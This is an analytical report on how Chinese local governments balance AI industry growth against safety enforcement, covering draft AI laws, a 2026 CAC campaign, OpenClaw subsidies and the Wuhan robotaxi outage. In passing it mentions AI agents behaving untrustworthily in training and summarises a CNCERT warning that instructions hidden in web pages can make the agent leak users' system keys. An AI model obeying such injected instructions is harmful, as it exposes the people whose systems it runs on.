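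The clauses on providers' responsibility in the Jiangsu, Wuxi and Hangzhou drafts largely repeat the national rules. They require providers of generative AI to prevent illegal output, review content and prepare for emergencies. Experts interviewed by the magazine want a national law to settle who is liable when AI injures someone.

The magazine also cites recent reports of AI agents behaving in untrustworthy ways during training as a reason to make algorithms easier to explain. But a patient's right to an explanation would not stop an agent from escaping a laboratory. Guangzhou's draft is more relevant to this problem. Yangcheng Evening News' *广州拟为人工智能立法* (2026) reports that it would ban systems such as self-driving cars and medical assistants if they lacked an effective safety mechanism for intervening. That rule would apply to products in use, not to models under development.

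Some of the pressure for stricter rules comes from people outside the regulators. When Nanjing's legislature discussed its draft in June, a deputy who is also vice-president of an engineering company asked for a city ethics committee and advance ethical review of major public projects (余, 徐 and 肖, 2026, *南京立法护航AI“一人公司”创新创业*). Some companies may want such rules because they buy AI and would suffer if it failed.

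### Copying, convergence or a race

The later drafts contain more duties than the earlier laws, which is evidence against the idea that cities are weakening the text of their laws to attract companies. It is little evidence about enforcement, because a city can adopt a strict clause and then ignore it. Nearly all the new laws were still drafts in October, and Suzhou's has been in force for only a few days.

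Many of the similarities between local AI laws come from copying. Jiangsu's drafters had no national AI law to work from, so they borrowed from Shanghai, Shenzhen and elsewhere when they defined the AI industry, according to Xinhua Daily's *“词元”首次写入江苏省地方性法规* (2026). The laws are also similar because they build on the same national rules on filing, labelling and ethics review. Wen sees the similar clauses as a sign that local governments have begun to agree on how to supervise AI, but a city could also copy a clause because it is the safest thing to put in a draft.

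Cities compete over who can claim to be first. Hangzhou's development commission drafted AI rules that would make the city the leading place for AI innovation. 黄 (2026) reports in *首次将“开源开放”设为独立章节 杭州“AI新规”请你来提意见* that the draft has the country's first separate chapter on open source and the first policy system for one-person companies, businesses whose founders rely on AI instead of staff. Suzhou describes its own law as the first local one to support such companies. Almost all these claims are about promoting the industry.

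Hangzhou's draft would also loosen some rules by exempting open-source data from some liability and allowing somewhat wider use of copyrighted works for training. But it would introduce graded safety assessments for open-source technology. If other cities copied the exemption but left out the assessments, that would be evidence of a race to the bottom. Jiangsu's final text could provide an early test, since several cities in Jiangsu compete with Hangzhou for AI companies.

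瞭望 describes only one check on compliance, and it focused on growth. Shenzhen's legislature inspected how officials had carried out the 2022 law and found that some departments announced new uses for AI but did not follow through. It called for more applications, and the city acted on the advice. A legislature could inspect risk assessments in the same way, and publishing the results would make it easier for superiors to see how officials perform on safety.

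### Targets that cities can count

Local AI plans set many numerical targets for growth. A draft Hangzhou plan, *杭州市建设人工智能产业发展高地实施方案（2025年版）* (2025), aimed for two world-class foundation models, at least 25 influential models for particular industries, 700 sizeable core AI companies and more than 100 billion yuan in investment funds, all by the end of 2025. A draft from Guangzhou's science bureau (广州市科技局), *广州市促进人工智能产业链高质量发展行动方案（2024—2026年）*, set goals of 10 AI parks, 100 demonstration projects and 1,000 key companies. Neither plan's headline goals include a safety result.

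Cities also compare themselves with each other. *厦门市人工智能产业发展规划（2025—2027年）* (2024), from Xiamen's data bureau (厦门市数据管理局), has a chapter comparing the city with others, which looks at institutional reform in Tianjin, the use of AI in the wider economy in Nanjing, the concentration of companies in Hangzhou and company innovation in Guangzhou. In 2026 Xiamen began offering up to 10 million yuan for advanced research projects and 30 million for new AI platforms, according to China Daily's *Xiamen rolls out new AI industry policies* (2026). The comparisons are evidence that cities watch their rivals, as any competition requires, but a mayor might watch them to win tax revenue as much as promotion.

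Local targets for AI use do not show the target amplification found for growth. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a national goal of 90 per cent adoption of new smart devices and AI agents by 2030. Jiangsu has a 90 per cent target for the same year, according to Xinhua's *China's Jiangsu unveils AI action plan to boost smart economy* (2026). Guangzhou's target is over 90 per cent, according to GMT8 Press' *By 2030, the penetration rate of new generation smart terminals* (2026). Both are close to the national goal, perhaps because 90 per cent leaves little room to go higher.

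Jiangsu's draft law would add another kind of target. It would require governments at county level and above to open up tasks and places where companies can use AI, and it would set up a system to evaluate and reward them for how much they open. This would give officials another reason to agree to AI companies' requests.

### AI revenue is hard to compare

A promotion tournament requires a result that superiors can compare across provinces, and AI revenue is not yet one. An official told reporters that Guangdong's core AI industry exceeded 300 billion yuan in 2025, about a quarter of the national total (China Daily, *Guangdong's AI industry exceeds 300 billion yuan, grows over 40 percent*, 2026). That implies a national total of about 1,200 billion yuan. But Zhejiang reported about 680 billion yuan in core AI revenue for the same year (环球网, *拼抢新赛道!2026年各地拓展“人工智能+”有何新动向?*, 2026). That would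 be 57 per cent of the implied total.

Adding Jiangsu makes the figures even harder to reconcile. The newspaper 扬子晚报 (2026) reports that the province's AI industry earned 243 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, 17.3 per cent more than a year earlier. That implies about 207 billion in the first half of 2025, or 414 billion for the whole year if the second half was similar. The three provinces together would have earned about 1,390 billion yuan that year, more than the implied national total, even without Beijing or Shanghai.

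The provinces are probably using different definitions. When Shenzhen passed its law in 2022, the national industry classification had no category for AI and no common statistical standard existed. A city can therefore raise its reported AI revenue by counting more of its software and electronics companies as AI companies. This would be easier than inventing output and might not count as fraud.

Superiors who know that other revenue can be relabeled as AI revenue may give AI revenue little weight in promotion decisions. They could instead look at things that are harder to relabel, such as a famous company's headquarters or a well-known new model. That could make safety worse, because a city that depends on one famous company has more to lose from punishing it.

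### How provinces took up the national AI plan

Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Development of New Generation of Artificial Intelligence in China*, traced provincial policies that cited the State Council's 2017 AI plan. They compared the goals in central and provincial documents by counting references to topics such as national security, defence and international competition. They then looked for combinations of provincial characteristics that were associated with fast or wide-ranging adoption.

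Provinces put substantial money and effort into AI, but they prioritised their local economies and did not share the centre's security ambitions. Politically and economically powerful provinces adopted policies faster and adapted them more to local needs. Between 2017 and May 2023, local governments issued more than 6,000 policies that mentioned AI, including over 500 with AI in the title.

The study supports the idea that provinces see AI mainly as a source of growth. But "security" in the study means things like defence and national power, so a province that ignored security was not necessarily ignoring harm to users. The data also end before the generative AI rules took effect in August 2023, so they can't show how provinces have enforced those rules.

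### Governments as investors and customers

Local governments fund AI companies as well as regulate them. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path* (Cheng and Lim, 2025) examines the state as an investor, regulator and customer of private AI companies, using corporate constitutions, contracts, policy documents and case studies of companies such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and iFlytek. It finds that local governments steer companies more through grants, tax breaks and other funding than through coercion. State investors usually hold minority stakes and influence decisions through board seats or special shares, while the founders run the company.

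These ties could weaken enforcement for reasons unrelated to promotion. A city that owns part of a company loses money when regulators suspend the company's product. If the city also uses the company's software, a suspension could disrupt city services.

Governments can also use funding to enforce rules. A city could withhold a grant until a company passes a safety test, and a small company might fear losing the grant more than a modest fine. Companies with plenty of private money would care less. Cheng and Lim describe how governments influence companies but do not try to measure the results, so their study cannot show whether subsidised companies break more rules or receive lighter penalties.

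### Is leniency Beijing's choice?

Beijing may want weak enforcement, so finding it would not prove that local leaders were undermining Beijing. The law professor Angela Zhang argues in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that Chinese AI law is strategically lenient. She says the rules signal the government's support for the industry as well as its limits, and that light regulation gives Chinese companies a short-term advantage. She warns that regulators could then fall behind and respond only after an accident.

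If Zhang is right, a provincial office that overlooks a missing ethics review may be doing roughly what Beijing wants. Changing how officials win promotion would then have little effect until Beijing changed its own priorities. Zhang's argument fits the softening of the generative AI measures before they took effect, and the central framework in which AI development is the first priority. It fits political content less well, since Beijing has been strict about that throughout.

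To tell whether light enforcement comes from local interests or from Beijing's leniency, researchers would have to look at rules that Beijing clearly wants enforced. If AI hubs enforced those rules less strictly than other places with similar resources, local interests would be the more likely cause. If enforcement was equally light everywhere and central inspectors did not object, Beijing's leniency would be the better explanation.

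Beijing has objected to duplicated investment, one result of local competition. At a central conference on cities in July 2025, Xi Jinping asked whether every province needed to develop the same industries, naming AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. The next month, the planning agency said it would prevent disorderly competition in AI and encouraged provinces to build on their own strengths.

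These warnings are good evidence that central leaders believe the rivalry exists, though they concern wasted money rather than unsafe products. They did not end local enthusiasm, and many provinces' work reports mentioned AI in January 2026. But 环球网 found some specialisation. Hebei planned to develop data labelling and computing centres, while Henan wanted test bases for AI in medicine and farming. If provinces want different kinds of companies, each company can threaten to move to fewer places, so officials should be less afraid to inspect it.

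### Filing as an achievement

Filing is a safety duty, but local governments also present it as an industrial success. In July 2026 Jiangsu's government reported to the provincial legislature on its progress in AI. According to 扬子晚报, it reported that 92 large models and 402 algorithms had completed filing with the central CAC by the end of June. Six months earlier the totals were 66 and 283. The same report covered AI revenue, companies and computing capacity. Beijing's government has also celebrated having more filed models than any other province.

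This gives local officials a reason to make sure companies file. Many public chatbots cannot lawfully launch without filing, so the province gets its new product only if the company follows the procedure. In the earlier illustration, growth and safety effort competed because k was positive. For filing, k may be negative, in which case rivalry between provinces could increase compliance.

A count of filings measures how many companies passed but doesn't show how carefully anyone checked them. A provincial office that rejects a weak application lowers the province's total, at least for a while. If leaders want a higher total, the office may forward weak applications to Beijing and leave the central reviewers to find the faults.

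Guangzhou's draft would bring the two roles closer together by providing for a centre to help companies with filing, testing and technical problems. Good advice could improve applications and save inspectors time, but it could also teach companies how to pass the assessment without making their models safer outside it. A cash subsidy for each completed filing would increase both the benefit and the risk, since companies would have more reason to file and officials would be paying for the number of filings.

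Jiangsu's count of filed models rose by 39 per cent in six months. That alone doesn't show lax review, because more companies may have built models or applicants may have learned what reviewers want. The share of each province's applications that the central CAC sends back would be better evidence. A high share in provinces with ambitious AI targets would suggest that their offices were approving applications too readily.

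### The 2026 campaign

The CAC's campaign against misuse of AI, which began in April 2026, gives the broadest picture of enforcement. As well as breaches of the filing and labelling rules, its first phase targeted the deliberate contamination of training data. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (July 2026), a law firm's monthly digest, summarises the results that the CAC published on 6 July:

| Target | Number |
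|---|---|
| AI products, including websites, apps and agents | Over 14,000 |
| Illegal or harmful items of content | Over 6 million |
| Accounts | Over 26,000 |
| AI-related goods taken off sale | Over 1,300 |
| Open-source datasets taken down | 9 |

The numbers are large enough to show that the rules have some effect. But the figure for AI products does not separate unfiled services from unlabelled content, so it cannot show how strictly officials enforced the labelling rules. The Chinese term for the action regulators took against the products, *chuzhi*, can mean anything from a warning to a shutdown. The totals include no fines and no breakdown by province. They also do not show the size of the penalty or the chance of getting caught, which would both matter to a company deciding whether to label its content.

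The CAC also described the work of five provincial-level offices. Beijing's office combined companies' own checks with regular patrols, technical screening and follow-up of tips. Zhejiang's office ordered corrections after checking models' ability to filter content, the safety of their training data and possible contamination. Shanghai's office set more detailed requirements for different types of platform and helped platforms improve their complaint systems. Jiangsu's office opened a channel for reports from the public, and Guangdong's set up joint supervision with other departments.

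All five places have large AI industries, so this is some evidence that AI hubs don't simply refuse to enforce the rules. Zhejiang, whose capital is Hangzhou, is the most interesting case because its office examined training data, which outsiders can hardly see. If enforcement there were simply selective, we would expect the office to check only visible labels.

This evidence is still weak because the CAC chose which offices to praise and listed what they did without measuring how well they did it. The offices were also working during a central campaign, with instructions on what to look for. Officials may behave differently outside a campaign, as the swings in pollution control suggest.

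Large companies carried out part of the campaign themselves. Alibaba improved its keyword blocking, and DeepSeek added software to detect abnormal training data. Huawei added checks for filing and labelling to its app store, so an app can fail a check even if its home city never inspects it. A mayor has less influence over an app store's checks than over a city office's, though the store's owner may not want to lose a popular app.

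### Content and other dangers

The campaign focused mostly on content. Even its checks on training data and filters concern what a model may output. The second phase was to cover false information, violent and vulgar material, impersonation, harm to minors and paid manipulation of online discussion. Some of these are real dangers to users, but none involves a model escaping control or helping someone build a weapon.

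Other authorities have also acted on content. In January 2026 the broadcasting regulator ran a campaign against AI-altered videos. That month a court also heard an appeal in a case that Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (January 2026) describes as China's first in which an AI service provider was sentenced over pornography. Company managers have far more to fear from a criminal sentence than from a request to correct a label.

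For most other dangers, local governments mainly offer advice. Jiangsu's industry department organised guidelines on AI security in factories. *Jiangsu Formulates New Guidelines for AI Application Security in the Manufacturing Sector* (2026), from the provincial government, describes them as guidance for companies setting up their own security systems. The guidelines address a real risk unrelated to political speech, but the department that organised them is also responsible for the industry's growth.

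This division of work may explain part of the difference, because industry departments are responsible for increasing AI revenue and cyberspace offices are not. Beijing's own concern with content would have the same effect. Strict content control and light supervision elsewhere would therefore not be enough to show that competition for promotion was to blame.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing the two kinds of duty in different cities. Let C be the number of penalties for content and O the number for other safety failures. The comparison is

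R = (O/C in cities that depend on AI companies) / (O/C in other cities)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a city dependent on AI companies punishes 200 content violations and 10 other failures, while another city punishes 50 and 10. The first city punishes 0.05 other failures per content violation and the second punishes 0.20, so R is 0.05/0.20, or 0.25. The first city issues more penalties in total, but a much smaller share of them are for other failures. A shortage of inspectors would not explain this gap if it reduced both kinds of penalty by the same proportion.

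R could also be low because companies in AI hubs have better engineers and fewer safety failures. Researchers would need independent tests of the same companies' products to rule that out. They would also need local penalty decisions that name the company, the violation and the fine. The campaign's national totals can't show whether cities that depend on AI companies are more lenient.

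## Two AI cases from 2026: agent subsidies and robotaxis

Two episodes from spring 2026 show more closely how individual local governments balance growth against safety. In March, districts and industrial zones offered money to people who used or developed an AI agent called OpenClaw, while central cybersecurity bodies were warning about it. On 31 March, more than 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis stopped in the streets of Wuhan, and the central government then reportedly froze new permits across the country.

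### A week of subsidy plans

OpenClaw is an open-source program that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released in November 2025. According to *Case Study* (2026) by IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, users instruct it through chat apps such as WhatsApp. It can then compile research, draft emails or answer customers on its own, using a separate language model to decide what to do. Chinese users call it "the lobster", after its logo.

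Longgang, an industrial district of Shenzhen, was the first to offer subsidies, publishing a draft on 7 March. The Wuxi High-tech Zone followed two days later, according to Caixin's *Chinese Cities Race to Build AI-Agent Hubs Around OpenClaw* (2026). The table also draws on Baptista's *Chinese tech hubs promote OpenClaw AI agent despite security warnings*, Nikkei Asia's *OpenClaw becomes latest AI craze for China's local governments*, Shenzhen Daily's *Longhua unveils draft policy to accelerate AI agent industry* (2026) and *Nanjing Qixia District and Jiangning District issue "Raise Crayfish" policy* (2026).

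| Date | Place | Main offer |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March | Longgang district, Shenzhen | Up to 10 million yuan in equity investment |
| By 9 March | Hefei High-tech Zone, Anhui | Up to 10 million yuan in funding |
| By 9 March | Changshu, Jiangsu | Free installation and training, awards for good applications |
| 9 March | Wuxi High-tech Zone, Jiangsu | Up to 5 million yuan for uses in manufacturing |
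| 10 March | Longhua district, Shenzhen | Up to 20 million yuan for key projects |
| By 11 March | Qixia district, Nanjing | Free installation and computing power |

Cheng (2026), in *China's OpenClaw push*, counted six such plans within a week, including one from Xiaoshan in Hangzhou, and found their methods nearly identical. Longhua and Nanjing's Jiangning district bring the total to at least eight. Shanghai held a developer competition instead.

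Longgang's draft, *深圳市龙岗区支持OpenClaw&OPC发展的若干措施*, has ten measures. A company could claim back up to 40 per cent of the cost of buying or building OpenClaw agents, to a maximum of 2 million yuan a year. Developers could receive up to 2 million yuan for contributing important code, writing add-ons for local industries or connecting OpenClaw to robots. The best demonstration projects could get up to 4 million yuan. The district would also pay 30 per cent of the price of a "lobster box", a storage device with the software ready to run. It offered one-person companies two months of free accommodation and up to 18 months of cheaper office space.

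### The warnings from Beijing

On 10 March the national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, issued a risk alert. *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw* (Liao and Chen, 2026) summarises the dangers it described. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, and OpenClaw may leak the user's system keys when it reads the page. The agent can misunderstand a request and delete important emails. Some add-ons are malicious and can steal passwords. Weak default settings can let an intruder take control of the whole system.

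More advice followed quickly. The National Vulnerability Database, which is attached to a ministry, published guidance on 11 March. CNCERT and an industry association followed on 22 March with recommendations for individual users, companies, cloud providers and developers. *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* (Cui, 2026) reports that many installations were directly exposed to the public internet. *China's OpenClaw frenzy draws security warnings amid nationwide uptake* (MLex, 2026) interprets the early warnings as an attempt to cool demand.

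Other central signals were more encouraging. China Policy's *China's OpenClaw boom* reports that central authorities had no unified policy and seemed to be quietly allowing local experiments, although government agencies and state-owned companies had reportedly been told not to install OpenClaw on work devices. A state-backed supercomputing platform also gave each OpenClaw user 10 million tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, and then sold more at 0.1 yuan per million. The gift was therefore worth only 1 yuan, but local officials could reasonably have taken it as a sign that Beijing did not object to the tool itself.

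Longgang and Wuxi published their drafts before the alert of 10 March, so neither can have ignored it when writing them. But Baptista reported on 9 March that regulators and state media had already raised concerns. Longgang also kept promoting OpenClaw after the alert. On 14 March it held a conference on the program with the AI company Moonshot, whose engineers installed it free for visitors and gave them trial access to Moonshot's own version.

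None of this broke a binding rule. The central bodies explained how to use OpenClaw more safely but did not forbid local governments to subsidise it. A district could have followed the advice and still paid the subsidies by requiring recipients to install it securely.

### One draft with a security condition, one without

Wuxi's draft did attach a condition, requiring cloud platforms that offer OpenClaw to block access to sensitive data directories. The zone would also explore setting up a centre to advise companies on compliance, including on sending data abroad and protecting intellectual property. The Wuxi government (2026) also listed ordinary incentives, including 500,000 yuan for nationally approved projects that develop specialised industrial models and up to three years of free office space for one-person companies.

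None of Longgang's ten measures has a security condition. The closest provisions are a promise to remove sensitive details from the public data that the district opens up and an offer of compliance advice to exporters. Neither limits what an agent can do on a company's computer. The gap is most serious in the first measure, which would pay developers to write add-ons without requiring anyone to check them for malicious code. Malicious add-ons were one of the dangers that CNCERT described three days later. 前海管理局's *前海OPC社区配套支持措施*, from another part of Shenzhen, also offers OpenClaw installation without a security condition.

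Wuxi's condition would prevent only some of the harm. If a platform blocks access to payroll files, a hidden instruction can't make the agent leak them, but the agent could still delete emails or install a bad add-on. The condition also wouldn't protect someone who installs the program on a home computer.

Even so, Wuxi's draft fits the tournament explanation poorly. Its officials were competing for much the same developers two days after Longgang's announcement, yet they added a security restriction and offered a smaller maximum subsidy. Rivalry therefore did not force every zone to leave security out. Wuxi was targeting factories, whose owners have trade secrets to protect, so the restriction may have made the offer more attractive to them. This is the case in the earlier model where growth and safety work help each other.

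Checking add-ons before paying for them probably would not have cost Longgang much either. Longgang may have skipped the checks more out of haste, or because superiors gave no credit for security, than from a deliberate choice to sacrifice safety for growth.

### What governments adopted later

It is unclear whether Longgang ever put its draft, which left the starting date blank, into force. Later provincial policies mainly support one-person AI companies and do not centre on OpenClaw.

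Three Jiangsu departments adopted such a policy in July. The Jiangsu government's *Jiangsu Issues Measures to Support AI OPC Innovation and Development* (2026) lists cheaper computing power and help with model deployment, housing and finance, and ends with stronger "security governance and safeguards". 新基建投融圈's *《安徽省推进人工智能OPC创新创业发展行动方案（2026—2028年）》印发* (2026) summarises Anhui's plan for 2026 to 2028, which aims for at least 30 communities and 3,000 teams. In November Zhejiang asked Hangzhou, Ningbo, Wenzhou and Jiaxing to try out support policies, according to 第一财经's *浙江：支持杭州等地人工智能OPC创新发展先行先试工作* (2026).

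Jiangsu's measures show that a provincial government could include security in a policy to attract AI start-ups. The measures came from different officials than the March drafts did and covered a broader subject, so they don't show that the central warnings changed those drafts.

Beijing's response also remained advisory. MLex's *China's cybersecurity standards body issues draft guidance on OpenClaw AI agent* reports that TC260 drafted security requirements for deploying and using such agents. The agent guide TC260 issued in July is voluntary.

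### Fear of falling behind

An official in an eastern province told Nikkei Asia that many local governments were doing this simply to follow a trend. She said officials had to keep talking about AI because "otherwise you may appear to lag behind". Her province had little AI industry, but her city had set up an AI task force with nine working groups and was preparing its own OpenClaw policy.

This fits a promotion tournament well, since a city can only lag behind relative to others. It also fits a weaker motive, in which officials want to show superiors that they share Beijing's priorities but don't expect promotion for it. The remark came from one anonymous official, who did not say who would notice if a city lagged or what would happen to it.

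Her government had gone through something similar in 2025 with the language model DeepSeek. Local governments across China raced to use it for drafting documents, analysing data, answering the public and even drawing up policies. A year later her office mostly used ByteDance's Doubao, and talk of DeepSeek had died down. The fact that so many governments adopted DeepSeek at the same time suggests that officials did not choose it only because it suited their work.

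Some of these projects do seem useful, though. Shenzhen's Futian district built "digital employees" on DeepSeek in 2025 and launched a version based on OpenClaw in March 2026. China Daily's *AI assists smart governance in Futian* (2026) reports that it can review the documents for a change of health permit within minutes, a task that could take staff a full working day. The developer says the system runs on the government's external network with existing cloud security. Futian's leaders could have wanted both faster services and an achievement to show their superiors.

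### Career rewards in Longgang

Longgang provides unusually direct evidence that adopting new technology can help an official's career. Since 2024 the district has looked for ways to use new products in public building and equipment projects. Xinhua's *从“建项目”到“育场景”* (2026) reports that Longgang treats officials' record of innovation in this scheme as an important consideration when selecting and appointing them. The district's science bureau, discipline committee and audit office also listed matters for which officials will not be blamed if an experiment fails.

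The scheme therefore rewards officials for trying new technology and reduces the penalty if it goes wrong. But it covers public projects, not the OpenClaw subsidies. It also applies to officials the district appoints, not to Longgang's own leaders, who depend on Shenzhen.

They have had successes to show their superiors. On 28 September a commission of Guangdong's Party committee backed Longgang's plan to become a provincial test zone for AI and robotics, as the Southern Metropolis Daily reporter 颜 (2026) describes in *广东省委深改委点名支持深圳龙岗*. In October the national planning agency chose the public projects scheme as a national model.

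颜's *龙岗建设省级AI实验区，两年后将落地千个智能应用标杆场景* (2026) reports that Longgang then set targets of more than 90 per cent uptake of smart devices and agents by 2028, along with 1,000 showcase uses of AI and an industry worth 100 billion yuan. Jiangsu and Guangzhou had kept the national deadline unchanged, but Longgang's is two years earlier. This is target amplification by moving the date forward instead of raising the percentage. The plan calls for safe deployment but sets no numerical target for it.

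Cheng argues that high-tech zones now compete over how many agents they have running and how much computing power those agents use, rather than over companies and staff. Longgang's draft only partly supports this. Most of its subsidies depend on what a company spends or whether officials select its project, but a 30 per cent refund on some model fees rewards use directly. If superiors began to compare zones on use, companies could easily inflate the figure by having agents repeat pointless tasks.

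Longgang has also made large announcements that cost relatively little. In September it offered companies 100 billion free tokens, according to 颜's *又一龙搭子投入使用，龙岗将AI全面嵌入企业服务体系* (2026). Each company could claim up to 1 billion, which a district data official valued at about 10,000 yuan. At that rate, the whole offer was worth about 1 million yuan, and it would run out after 100 companies claimed the maximum.

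### Rivalry, revenue or a shared signal?

Longhua's plan looks most like a move in a tournament. Three days after Longgang's draft, Longhua offered a maximum twice as large. The two are districts of Shenzhen, so the same city leaders can compare them. Both drafts offer amounts "up to" a maximum, so the totals actually paid could be quite different.

The other plans are harder to explain this way. Leaders in Wuxi, Hefei and Longgang answer to three different provinces and do not normally compete for the same posts. In Shi and Xi's study of mine safety, competition between cities almost disappeared at provincial borders, but the OpenClaw plans spread across them within days. The zones may have been competing for start-ups, which can move between provinces more easily than officials can.

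The zones may also have been responding to the same signal from Beijing. The National People's Congress opened on 5 March, and Longgang cited a recent central government report that backed future industries. Longgang also presented its draft as a way to carry out Shenzhen's existing plan for one-person companies. Each zone could have acted for these reasons without knowing about the others, although such similar measures in so few days suggest some copying.

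Tax revenue is a weaker motive for subsidizing one-person companies than for subsidizing large AI companies. A one-person company employs almost nobody and may earn little for years, while the district provides its office and computing power. Jobs may matter more. Nikkei Asia links the promotion of one-person companies to worries about unemployment, and graduates who start a company are not looking for work. Longgang has better economic reasons than most districts, since it has about 13,000 companies in the AI and robotics supply chain. The anonymous official's province has no such base, so appearances are a more plausible motive there.

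### How cities bring in robotaxis

Anyone can download OpenClaw, but a robotaxi company needs permission to use public roads. Under national trial rules from 2021, provincial and city departments choose the test roads, review companies' applications and supervise the vehicles. A company normally starts with tests, then carries passengers, and may later charge fares.

Cities want this business despite the inspections it requires. Shenzhen's 2026 plan to improve conditions for companies (*深圳市2026年优化市场化营商环境工作方案*) promises to speed up the commercial use of driverless vehicles and open test roads across the city. The same item includes a government platform to supervise the vehicles. Shenzhen thus treats supervision as part of attracting the industry, which makes sense because passengers have to trust the service.

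Companies also have an incentive to expand quickly. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a reprinted Bloomberg report, cites an estimate that the industry will be worth 83.1 billion yuan by 2030. Baidu's service, Apollo Go, had hundreds of vehicles in more than a dozen cities.

A mayor who welcomes robotaxis may gain investment and a reputation for new technology, but may also anger taxi drivers. In 2024 Wuhan residents protested against Apollo Go because they feared that taxi drivers would lose their work. Regulators froze approvals late that year to calm the public and resumed them in early 2025.

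### The Wuhan outage

On 31 March 2026 more than 100 Apollo Go cars stalled on Wuhan's streets, stranding passengers and disrupting traffic. Local police said a system fault was the likely cause. By 29 April Baidu had still not commented.

In April three central agencies, including MIIT, met officials from cities with robotaxis or driverless pilots. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that the agencies had instructed local governments to review their own programmes in full and strengthen safety monitoring. On 29 April Bloomberg reported that China had stopped issuing new licences for cars that can drive without human intervention. Companies could not add robotaxis to their fleets, start new tests or enter another city. Baidu's service in Wuhan was also closed while local authorities investigated.

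Reuters could not immediately verify the freeze, and the ministries did not respond to its questions. Baidu's rivals Pony.ai and WeRide said their services were running normally. Pony.ai also said its preparations in Changsha and Hangzhou were going as planned. Those preparations are compatible with a freeze, because a company can prepare for a launch before it has a licence.

At the end of April it was unclear how long the freeze would last, though the earlier one had lasted several months. A freeze on new licences stops risk from growing but does not reduce the risk from cars already on the road. If Baidu's fleets elsewhere had the same fault, the freeze would not repair it.

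The city officials who had to look for safety problems in the self-reviews also had a reason to overlook them. They worked for the governments that had approved the fleets, and a serious finding would cast doubt on those approvals. A central team that reviewed vehicle records and tested the cars itself would have less reason to overlook a fault.

### Why one city's failure stopped the others

The freeze penalized every robotaxi city for a failure in Wuhan. This gives each city a reason to care about safety, but a limited one, because most of the harm from its carelessness falls on other cities.

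Suppose 12 cities have robotaxis and a freeze costs each of them 100 million yuan (these numbers are invented). Careless supervision in one city raises the chance of a freeze by 5 percentage points. The expected cost to all 12 is 0.05 × 12 × 100 million, or 60 million yuan, but the careless city bears only 5 million of it. If looser supervision brings that city more than 5 million yuan in investment, its leaders gain even if the cities as a group lose. Closing Baidu's service in Wuhan partly corrected this incentive by imposing an extra loss on the city where the failure happened.

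A shared penalty can also discourage reporting. A city that reports a small outage might trigger a freeze for everyone, so its leaders and the company would both prefer to fix the problem quietly. They could not do this in Wuhan because the cars had stopped in traffic, in public view.

MIIT had begun work on a mandatory national standard for automated driving before the outage, so the standard is not simply a response to Wuhan. It would set a minimum for every vehicle, whichever city approves it, which could leave cities less room to compete by accepting weaker technology. Cities could still compete on how many cars they allow and how closely they monitor them, and those choices also affect what happens when a whole fleet stops at once.

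### Did competition for promotion cause the outage?

The April reports describe a technical failure and do not identify a rule that Baidu or Wuhan broke. Even a carefully supervised fleet can fail, so to blame competition for promotion, investigators would have to find that Wuhan's officials had approved too many cars, ignored earlier faults or relaxed a permit condition to stay ahead of other cities.

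The response afterwards does not look like local protection either. Officials suspended the service of Baidu, the country's largest robotaxi provider, while they investigated. Passengers and drivers in Wuhan had suffered the disruption, and the city had less to lose from a suspension than Beijing, where Baidu has its headquarters, would have had.

Cities want robotaxis for revenue, investment and prestige. Their leaders' hopes of promotion could also play a part, since visiting superiors can easily see a large fleet. But no one has compared robotaxi cities by their leaders' promotion prospects, so the motives are hard to separate.

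### Why Beijing could act faster on robotaxis

In Wuhan's case, central agencies called in city officials and reportedly stopped new licences within a month. They could do this because companies need official permission to expand. Beijing had no similar way to stop people installing OpenClaw. It could have told districts to stop paying subsidies, but the known warnings were about safe use, and Beijing had reasons to support agents. It doesn't seem to have tried to stop the districts in March, so the subsidies don't show that it had lost control of them.

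The harms also differed in how visible they were. Superiors can see at once that something has gone wrong when a line of taxis stalls, but a leaked password may go unnoticed for months, and nobody may connect it to a subsidised installation. If an agent later caused a widely reported failure, such as shutting down a hospital's records, Beijing might act on agents as quickly as it did on robotaxis.

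Both cases are well known for reasons that make them unrepresentative. Reporters covered OpenClaw because so many districts promoted it at once, and would have had little reason to cover a zone whose officials read the warnings and dropped their plan. They covered Wuhan because more than 100 cars blocked the streets. A city where three cars stall every week and the company's staff quietly move them could have a worse safety record without attracting attention. Neither case involves the routine work of provincial cyberspace offices, such as checking labels or finding unfiled chatbots, where a lenient decision may leave no public trace.

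## Evidence on the remedies Beijing has used

When local governments neglected pollution or workplace safety, Beijing sent in its own inspectors, moved local regulators under a higher level of government, blocked the promotion of officials who failed, and ordered sudden factory closures. Inspections and closures mostly had short-lived effects. Moving regulators and blocking promotions changed behaviour for longer, but had side effects. Beijing has applied only some of these remedies to AI, and the local offices that enforce its AI rules still depend on local Party committees.

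### Inspectors from the centre

In 2006 the environment ministry set up regional supervision centres. But it barred them from supervising local governments' daily environmental work, and a bureau in Beijing decided how to handle the cases they found, according to *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?*. The central inspections that followed in 2016 had much more authority. Officials of ministerial rank typically led the inspection teams, which spent about a month in each province.

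*Crackdowns in Hierarchies* (Karplus and Wu, 2019) matched the dates of these inspections with frequent pollution readings from coal power plants. Sulphur dioxide fell by 25 to 27 per cent on average during an inspection and returned to its earlier level afterwards. Letting residents file complaints against plants did not make the improvement last. Later estimates, which compare inspected cities with cities still waiting for an inspection, put the initial fall at 25 to 52 per cent and the reversal at 54 to 62 per cent. Plants probably cut pollution mainly by running sulphur-removal equipment they already had, which they could turn off when the inspectors left.

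A simple calculation shows why the reversal matters so much. Suppose inspectors spend one month in a city every two years, pollution falls by a quarter during the visit, and a share p of that fall lasts until the next one. The average reduction over the two years is

25% × (1 + 23p) / 24

The average reduction is about 1 per cent if none of the fall lasts, and nearly 11 per cent if 40 per cent of it does. The 11 per cent figure is probably too high, because it assumes the reduction doesn't shrink further after the first rebound.

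Pollution rebounded faster at plants answerable to the central government than at those answerable to city or lower governments. This may be because managers who report to Beijing outrank the city officials who are supposed to regulate their plants. Local leaders protecting local companies cannot explain the difference.

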